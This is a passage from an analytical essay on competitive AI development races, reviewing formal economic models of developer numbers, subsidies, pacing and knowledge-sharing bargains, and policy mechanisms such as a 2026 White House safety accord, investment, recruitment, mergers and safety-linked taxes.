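Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. The 50% research share is also an input. Nobody has measured κ, so Gan sets it to whatever value makes three racing developers choose that share. Gan therefore assumes, rather than shows, that three developers would race through takeoff in 18 months. Any haste that the other motives cannot explain is attributed to the prize, and Gan calculates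 what would change with two developers.

The results are sensitive to these choices. If κ stays the same but the prize makes up a quarter of what the industry stands to gain instead of half, three developers put only 8.4% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. That chance is lower than for two developers in the main scenario.

Gan also recalculates the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three developers then accept a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 1.7%, which is about seven times the reduction the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the main scenario. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario, so reducing the number of developers can lower the risk by less. Competition for the prize also accounts for less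 of the haste, because without it developers would still put 5.2% of their computing power into research, compared with 0.33% in the main scenario.

The model cannot be fitted if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At lower risks, impatience and the tendency to count only a third of the hazard would by themselves push developers past a 50% research share, so none of their haste could be attributed to the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these estimates, but anyone who disagrees has little reason to rely on the model's account of the race.

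The procedure also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and developers have more reason to get through quickly. In a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals put half their computing power into research would do better either by almost stopping research or by going as fast as possible. If κ keeps its original value, developers in a takeoff of nine or twelve months race at the 95% ceiling. In a 36-month takeoff, they reduce research to 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is 66%.

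### Audits without a speed limit

The American government's main agreement with the developers leaves their number and their speed alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies to four layers of control:

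- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which raises antitrust questions. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that governments may later turn these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by early December the companies had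 agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer could still choose its research share and would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still reduce risk by making developers put more into safety. If all three racing developers had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, about the same improvement as removing one of them. The chance would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed their speed.

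Some of the benefit would be lost because safer developers can risk moving faster. Under the higher safety requirement, they raise the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan does not model how well auditors work, so these figures don't measure what the accord will achieve.

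### Could two firms pace themselves?

Developers in Gan's model never revise their choice, so they cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that keep adjusting their speed, so each can slow down on that condition.

Safety research advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with safety research. If that firm moves ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress increases its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress reduces them at rate β. When both firms advance together, each firm's profits therefore grow in proportion to α − β.

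Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does. λ is the hazard of an all-out race, expressed as an equivalent constant rate. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms value the growth they would give up by pacing more than the safety they would gain, and they cannot sustain pacing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.

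With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example with λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing too, so it races unless it expects the rival to slow down once they are level.

Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to respond to cheating by racing from then on. If a rival takes L months to notice, a firm that races in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g), so at moderate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models could shorten this delay. The auditors required by the White House accord could do this if rivals learned their findings, but Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish them.

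Two firms may therefore be able to restrain themselves without a common rule, which makes Gan's 53% for a two-developer race look somewhat pessimistic. It is less clear whether one firm buying the other would be safer still. With the payoffs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a sole firm would keep all the profit from its own progress because no rival's progress would offset it. If the hazard were constant, the firm would hold back only when λ was above (1 − g)α. In the middle range it would race, whereas two firms that expected restraint from each other could pace themselves. A sole developer in Gan's model slows down because the prize is the same size however late it arrives. If being the only developer makes each advance more profitable, buying the last rival could remove a reason to wait.

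## Does backing one developer make the race safer, and which one?

An investor who cannot afford to buy out a developer's rivals could instead strengthen that developer, for example by paying for part of its computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a funder who wants a safer outcome can set the price each developer pays for computing power. It is the closest formal model to a policy of concentrating investment. In the model, a huge subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, but a moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely.

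### Buying performance and safety with the same chips

Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If X is the amount it spends on performance and Y the amount it spends on safety, then

p = BX^β and s = AY^α p^(−θ).

Here p is the system's performance and s is its safety odds, meaning the odds that it does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean a chance of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. The safety-performance tradeoff is θ. When θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its safety odds unless the developer does more safety work. If θ were negative, more capable systems would be easier to make safe.

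The developers then compete, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. Jensen and colleagues examine two cases, one in which any developer's system can cause the disaster and one in which only the winner's can.

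Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c. The extra safety work multiplies its safety odds by c^α, but its performance also rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies the safety odds by c^(−θβ). Together, these effects multiply the odds by c^(α−θβ), so growth makes the system safer only if α is greater than θβ.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with safety odds of 4, or an 80% chance of safety, gets four times the computing power. The extra safety work alone would double the odds to 8, but performance also doubles, which lowers them. If θ is 1.5, the doubled performance divides the odds by 2.83, leaving them at 2.83, or a 74% chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, it divides them by 1.41, leaving them at 5.66, or 85%. If two such developers grew this way and either could cause the disaster, the chance of disaster would rise from 36% to 45% when θ is 1.5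 and fall to 28% when θ is 0.5.

This example shows only how safety scales, because it holds the split between performance and safety fixed. A developer with cheaper chips can change both the split and the number of chips it buys. Jensen and colleagues therefore compute the equilibria and find that the same threshold applies when the developers are identical. Raising the price of computing power for everyone makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β (1 in the example) and more dangerous if θ is smaller.

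It is unclear which side of the threshold the real industry is on. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. This is mildly encouraging, but far from a measurement of θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### Moderate subsidies and enormous ones

The second of their four claims concerns a subsidy for only one developer. As the price that developer pays for computing power falls towards zero while its rival still pays full price, the chance of disaster also falls towards zero, because the rival becomes practically unable to compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap chips for safety. But the chance of disaster may rise at first. Unless θ is fairly low, the first price reductions increase the favoured developer's performance faster than its safety.

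The claim requires d to be greater than zero, so that a disaster costs a developer something even if it was going to lose the race. The payoffs show why this matters. Suppose that any developer's system can cause the disaster, and that a developer with a chance q of winning moves some chips from safety to performance. Each 1% of extra performance raises its chance of winning by about q(1 − q) percentage points. A disaster would cost it q, its expected prize, plus d. It gains from the move as long as the chance of avoiding disaster falls by less than q(1 − q)/(q + d) percent. With d at 0.1, a tenth of the prize, the limits are as follows:

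| Chance of winning (leader, laggard) | Largest fall in safety the leader accepts for 1% more performance | Largest fall the laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 75%, 25% | 0.22% | 0.54% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| 99%, 1% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. The laggard at first becomes more reckless, because it has less of a prize to lose, and becomes careful only when it has almost no chance of winning. If d were zero, the laggard would become more reckless the further it fell behind. If d were as large as the prize, the laggard would be more careful than in an even race once its chance of winning fell below a third. This arithmetic ignores how each developer responds to the other, but it shows how a moderate lead and an overwhelming one can have opposite effects on the laggard.

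An overwhelming lead also takes a great deal of computing power. In this contest, a 90% chance of winning requires nine times the rival's performance. With β at 0.5, that takes 81 times as much computing power for performance, and a 99% chance takes almost 10,000 times as much. A discouraged rival would cut its own spending and so lower the requirement, but a reduction of a third or a half would still leave it very high. A smaller advantage would be enough in a more decisive race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races are usually more dangerous.

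### Backing the stronger developer or the more careful one

When the budget is limited, the choice of developer matters. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other at performance research, and halve the price of computing power for either one.

If either system can cause the disaster and θ is low, meaning the tradeoff between capability and safety is mild, it is safer to subsidise the less productive developer. Both developers are willing to invest in safety in this case, and helping the more productive one would widen the gap and push the other to cut corners on safety. If θ is high, the less productive developer has strong reasons to cut corners anyway, so it is better to subsidise the more productive one and relieve some of the pressure on it. If θ is very high, it is safest to subsidise neither. If only the winner's system can cause the disaster,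 it is better to subsidise the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which capability makes safety harder and some in which it makes safety easier.

The model gives only qualified support for backing the developer that takes safety most seriously, which a funder worried about safety would probably prefer to do. Jensen and colleagues first define a safety-minded developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, meaning that A is low in the model. In their example, the true value of A is 10. The safety-minded developer knows this, while its rival believes A is higher and so thinks it can be safe with less effort.

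If only the winner can cause the disaster and the rival is sufficiently overconfident, it is better to back the careful developer, whatever the other parameters are. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, backing the rival can be safer. If either developer can cause the disaster, backing the careful one is not guaranteed to be better, even when their beliefs differ very widely.

The case for subsidising the careful developer is weaker still if being careful means expecting a disaster to do more harm. In one example, the careful developer expects twice as much harm as its rival does, and either can cause the disaster. Subsidising the less careful developer is then safer at every value of θ. In another example, where safety is ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, subsidising the careful developer is safer when θ is high enough.

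Subsidizing the careless developer can make the race safer because that developer reacts more strongly to competition. If it falls behind, it cuts its safety work sharply, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this by doing more. If it gets the subsidy, it feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while its careful rival does not cut back much in response. But a funder who openly favored careless developers would give every developer a reason to look careless.

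The result also depends on what the developers want. Every developer in the model values safety only because it would lose money or the prize in a disaster, and Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. They suggest that later research examine discounts given only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Such a discount would depend on the developer's conduct, so the funder would not have to judge its attitudes.

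Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model on a computer, not by mathematical proof. They let each developer adjust to the other until neither wanted to change, and accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tested. Most of the analysis covers two developers, and none of it lets developers enter or leave the race. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a rival goes bankrupt and sells its chips, or that a new company enters in the hope of getting the next subsidy.

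### A lead can be too large to give up

The claim that an enormous subsidy brings safety also assumes that performance determines who wins but not how much the winner gets, and that nobody gains by having advanced AI sooner. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake. Real developers do, since a better model earns more money even if no competitor is close.

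The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* profit from their own progress in this way. In that model, when the leader slows down to be careful, its rival keeps racing until it catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. An investor who had paid for the lead would have to accept losing it or pay for another one.

The model's equations also imply that a leader with a larger lead can be less willing to slow down. Take the earlier example, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's lowers them at rate 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Set the discount rate at 3 and the hazard at a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. A leader that is level with safety research can then expect 0.345 from racing forever, in units of its current profit rate. If it waits for a rival that is G behind, and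 both then keep pace with safety research, it can expect

0.333 + 0.067e^(−6G),

where G is measured in units of the progress a firm makes in one period at top speed. With a lead of 0.1 this comes to 0.370, so the leader waits. With a lead of 0.5 it comes to 0.337, so the leader races. The two choices are equally good when the lead is about 0.29.

Waiting benefits the leader mainly after the rival has caught up, because the two can then advance together without danger. A rival that is further behind takes longer to catch up, and its progress reduces the leader's profits in the meantime. In this example, the leader slows down at any hazard above 1, however large its lead. But if safety research is very far behind, the leader never slows down, because it would lose too much growth while waiting.

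This directly challenges the idea that a developer needs only a comfortable lead to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, a wider gap does make the leader safer, but that leader wants only to finish first. Whether a real leader would use its lead for safety depends on how much it earns by moving ahead, and perhaps on promises it made when it accepted the investment.

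### What falling behind does to the laggard

Giving one developer a lead puts others behind. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

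In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a race with a clear leader is safer than an even one if the rivals are only moderately hostile, so the laggard doesn't mind losing enough to take the risk, or if the laggard is so weak that cutting corners would hardly help it. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles by deploying early, and the danger falls if it catches up. The leader may also take more risks in response. The dangerous position is therefore to be behind but still in contention, and a moderate subsidy to a rival would put a developer there.

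The July 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar position. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

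The unsafe option carried a delayed risk. A winner who had chosen it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the race. Choosing it in half the rounds halved that risk. A player who finished behind faced no risk.

The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The findings about race position come from later exploratory analysis.

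After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing the unsafe option. Players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time on average. For a player at that average, being one step further ahead corresponds to about a 51% chance of choosing it, and being one step further behind to about 65%. The association with the rival's behaviour was stronger. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds were 84% higher, which corresponds to a 72% chance for the same player.

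The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It reverses for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. Among them, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that does not separate these situations, race position has no clear effect. Players also reached their positions through their own choices, not by random assignment, so the pattern does not show that falling behind caused the unsafe play.

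Under the experiment's rules, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked losing what it already had only if its gamble succeeded. An AI developer that caused a catastrophe would suffer whether it was ahead or behind. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how reckless a developer that was behind would be if it understood the danger, although it may be a fair guide to one that did not believe in the danger.

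In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company would do.

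The human results give a modest reason to worry about policies that widen the gap between developers. They are consistent with a wider gap making the leader more careful and the laggard less careful, but one unsafe move by a rival was associated with as large a change as about two steps of lead. If developers respond in the same way, a subsidy that makes the laggard less careful could undo much of the care it was meant to encourage in the leader.

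### Sharing knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stop

The leader could offer the laggard something in return for leaving the race, instead of trying to outrun it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain between two states competing to build transformative AI. In the model, the first state to achieve this breakthrough gains a lasting advantage.

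Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to develop transformative AI first, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader tries untested technology.

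*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, it poses so little threat that the leader prefers to keep its knowledge to itself. Under other assumptions, the bargain works for a wider range of gaps, or for none. Where ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain.

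High stakes can make agreement easier. In the same example, if the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any gap, because the race is no longer bad enough to be worth avoiding.

Paying the laggard in cash to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that stops falls further behind, and once it is no longer a threat, the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so neither has a reason to start the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Cash payments can last in other cases, such as when discoveries are rare. A single payment in advance requires an enforceable contract,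 because the laggard could otherwise take the money and keep racing. Companies can sign such contracts more easily than rival states can, so cash may work better between two developers in the same country.

The bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are damaging enough to make cheating unattractive. It can also survive if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, in which case the leader shares something on a fixed schedule.

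Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The technology-sharing terms were added after states without weapons, some of them close to being able to build their own, objected to the original American and Soviet draft. Researchers disagree about how much the sharing helped limit proliferation. Alliances with nuclear powers also discouraged it, and some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

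A subsidy to the leader can make such a bargain possible or end it. In the two-discovery example, helping the leader move from one discovery ahead to two would make an agreement possible, but helping it move from two to three would end an agreement that already worked. The funder would therefore need to know the size of the lead quite precisely, counting both developers' unpublished discoveries.

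## How could money, computing power and talent be steered to chosen developers?

A funder who knows which developer to back still has to get resources to it. Investors control the money, cloud and chip companies control the computing power, and researchers choose where they work. Giving one developer more resources is also easier than reducing what its rivals have.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What moves | What happens to other developers | Has anyone tried it for the sake of safety? |
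|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Investors | Money | They may lose funding, or lose nothing | Yes, in Anthropic's first funding round |
| Choice of employer | Researchers and engineers | Skill and know-how | They lose staff but keep their money and chips | Partly |
| Cheaper computing power | Cloud and chip companies | Chips, or time on them | They pay more or wait longer | Apparently only for commercial reasons |
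| Merger or assistance | Boards, owners and, in practice, staff | A whole organisation | One disappears and the rest keep racing | OpenAI promised it once and discussed it once |
| Public purchasing, second prizes and taxes | Governments | Revenue | They lose public contracts or pay more tax | Apparently not for frontier AI |
| Auctions, tax credits and tradable allowances | Regulators, then the companies themselves | Rewards, tax relief or permission to compute | They miss the reward or have to buy permission | No, these are academic proposals |

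### Investors who pay for safety

Anthropic is the main example of safety-motivated investment. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders did so primarily because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded research on AI risk, led the round. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor to such research, also took part. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that funding one was also a form of proliferation.

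His worry depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose three developers would each have 100, and an investor gives the most careful one another 60. If that money would otherwise have gone to the two rivals, they have 70 each and the careful developer has 160, which is 53% of an unchanged total of 300. If the rivals lose nothing, it has 44% of a larger total of 360. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a larger total brings AGI sooner and, in a crowded field, makes it more dangerous.

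Anthropic's existence probably did not make it much harder for OpenAI to raise money. Venture capitalists who backed Anthropic might otherwise have backed an AI start-up that cared less about safety, though a less capable start-up might also have sped up the field less. Anthropic more plausibly diverted money from a rival when the investor was a company like Google, which might otherwise have spent it on its own models. The dispute over how much money Anthropic diverted is unlikely to be settled, because nobody can observe what these investors would have done without it.

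The first round's effect on the number of developers is clearer, because it helped create a new one. Investors who wanted AI development to be safer therefore added a competitor, hoping that its conduct would make up for the increased competition.

Safety-motivated investors soon became a small part of the company's funding. Dubach puts its valuation at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, more than 650 times as much as the first round. People who buy shares on an exchange need not care about safety. Anthropic had already given investors a commercial reason to fund it in a 2023 pitch, which argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone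 to catch up. That is an argument for concentrating money in whichever developer leads, whether or not it is careful. Early backers can help a careful company become a contender, but they cannot control who funds it afterwards.

### Researchers who choose their employer

In June 2026, two of Google's best-known researchers announced within a week of each other that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, was going to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). By August, a quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind were joining Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (The Business Index, 2026). *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas,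 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's other recruits.

Departures like these can be a result of a developer's weakness as well as a cause of it. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reported on 23 June that DeepMind's models no longer held the top leaderboard places and that it was releasing models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. This was too soon for the loss of Shazeer and Jumper to have caused either problem. Researchers may prefer to join the leading developer, which would widen its lead. Google also kept its chips and revenue, so it could keep competing from behind, where a developer takes the most risks in several of the models of competition.

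It is hard to tell how many people choose Anthropic because of safety. Fore reports that, at the listing price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders held more than $100 million each. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already worried in August that people were joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers had begun to ask candidates about money. Some new staff also do work that has little to do with safety. Udinmwen (2026) describes in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* how Anthropic recruited Google's data centre specialists, whose work adds computing capacity and therefore probably speed.

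Amodei tries to use recruitment to change other companies as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top".

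This strategy does not require concentration and may even reduce it if it succeeds. When a rival copies the practice, candidates have one less reason to prefer Anthropic, so talent should spread out again. The industry would be safer because every developer had changed its behaviour, even though none had left.

The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes mostly from Amodei's own account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed them independently. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he predicted that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks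 of autonomous AI, and called legislation the only solution.

Researchers also choose between countries. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that between 2022 and 2025, China's share of the top AI researchers, counted by where they work, grew from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The figures come from research by Carnegie China, which published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. If safety-minded researchers moved to one American company, most of the top researchers would still work where they do now.

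### Cheaper computing power

A cloud company can favour a developer by charging it less or giving it credits or priority access to computing power. When chips are scarce, this leaves less for rivals than an investment of the same value would. An investment can bring in money from outside the industry, but when one developer uses more chips, the others have fewer until manufacturers make more.

Suppliers already favour particular developers in exchange for shares, licences or long contracts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has traced the terms of one such relationship, between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would license some of its technology to cover the cost, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years, Microsoft would also have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under the agreement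 if OpenAI had achieved AGI. That term appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

The agreement shows that a supplier will accept unusual conditions to work with a leading developer. However, the AGI condition limited what Microsoft could do with the technology and did not require OpenAI to be careful. A safety discount would need a different condition, such as requiring the developer to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research, and the price would rise if the developer broke that condition. Jensen and colleagues suggested studying this kind of discount.

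Suppliers have reasons not to offer such a discount. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a favoured customer may also be a competitor. A chipmaker earns more from many buyers than from two, and two buyers could bargain harder over prices. Unless somebody else paid for the discount, the supplier would give up income to make the whole industry safer, including its competitors' customers.

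### Mergers and promises to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came closer to AGI than it had. The promise was meant to prevent a late-stage race with too little time for safety precautions. If OpenAI had kept the promise, the leader would have gained a major rival's chips and staff, and one fewer developer would have been racing. The prospect of that help might also have given other developers a reason to be careful.

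The promise was weak, however. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a competitor was close enough and safe enough, and it left the details to separate agreements. No other developer had a contract to enforce the promise. It would also typically have taken effect only when a rival was close to success, which is when OpenAI's investors would have had the most money at stake.

OpenAI never used the clause, which the commentary *Their principles* describes as a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". The company's principles of April 2026 leave it out. They mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November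 2026, makes nearly the opposite argument about rivalry, crediting commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

The closest two leading developers have come to merging for safety reasons was probably in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Information and Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, testified in 2025 that he did not know which side made first contact. He had opposed the merger, while other directors were more favourable. The idea lapsed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

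In the same few days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. If the merger had gone ahead and these employees had left, Anthropic would have acquired a company without most of its researchers, who would have formed a new lab at Microsoft. There would still have been two developers, and they might well have been more hostile to each other. A board that sells a developer's shares, models and contracts cannot make its researchers work for the buyer. Competition authorities may also object to a merger between leading labs.

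### Second prizes and taxes

Governments can steer money by buying from some developers and taxing others. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri studied both with an all-pay contest, a model in which every team pays for its effort but only the winner collects the prize. Each team decides how much to invest in building AGI, which is worth 1 to the team that succeeds. If a team invests x and its rivals invest y in total, its chance of success is

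ax/(b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is. Each unit of investment costs c. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team wants to maximise its chance of winning and will spend as much as it can without expecting a loss. It therefore keeps investing until the total investment in the race, its own and its rivals', reaches

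a/c − b.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker one. The stronger team can break even with total investment of up to 3, and the weaker one only up to 2. The stronger team invests 3, the weaker one stays out, and the chance that anyone builds AGI is 30%. In general, only the team with the highest break-even limit takes part, unless several teams tie for the highest. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will probably never be very large.

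If the stronger team instead wants profit more than victory, it holds back and leaves room for its rival. In the example, the stronger team invests 0.75 and the weaker one 1.25, so there are two developers instead of one, but they invest 2 in total instead of 3. The chance that either builds AGI is 22.5%. A leader can therefore reduce the number of developers by spending so heavily that nobody else can afford to enter, but this does not slow the race.

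A government could offer a second prize by agreeing to buy a less advanced system. Suppose this prize is worth 0.4, and each team's chance of winning it alone could be as high as 50%. This adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to *a*. The stronger team now invests 5 instead of 3, and the chance of AGI rises from 30% to 33%. Naudé, writing for UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, argues that a second prize would encourage teams to invest and cooperate more and would make competition less intense. The model supports only the claim about investment. It has no variable for cooperation or precautions, so it cannot show whether the extra investment would make AGI safer.

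A tax that depends on safety looks more promising. Naudé and Dimitri propose that the government score the winning system's friendliness from 0 to 1 and tax away the remaining share of its value, so that a system with a score of 0.6 pays 40%. If the stronger team in the example expects a score of 0.6 and the weaker team expects 1, the stronger team would keep only 60% of the prize, which lowers its break-even limit from 3 to 1.4. The weaker team's limit is still 2, so the weaker but safer team invests and the stronger one stays out.

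This is a complete market-based way to select the safer developer, but it assumes that teams can predict their scores and that the government can collect the tax. A government may be unable to collect it from the owner of a system that dominates the world economy, or from anyone after a catastrophe. Developers could also move to a country with lower taxes, which is why Naudé and Dimitri want international coordination. Strict conditions in ordinary public contracts are easier to enforce, but a developer with enough private customers can refuse them.

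### Auctions, tax credits and tradable allowances

Some proposals reward safety without choosing a developer in advance. University of Maryland's *Harnessing Market Forces* (2025) describes an auction in which companies submit models to a regulator, along with bids that represent their spending on compliance. The regulator randomly pairs the models that meet a minimum standard and rewards the company with the more compliant model in each pair.

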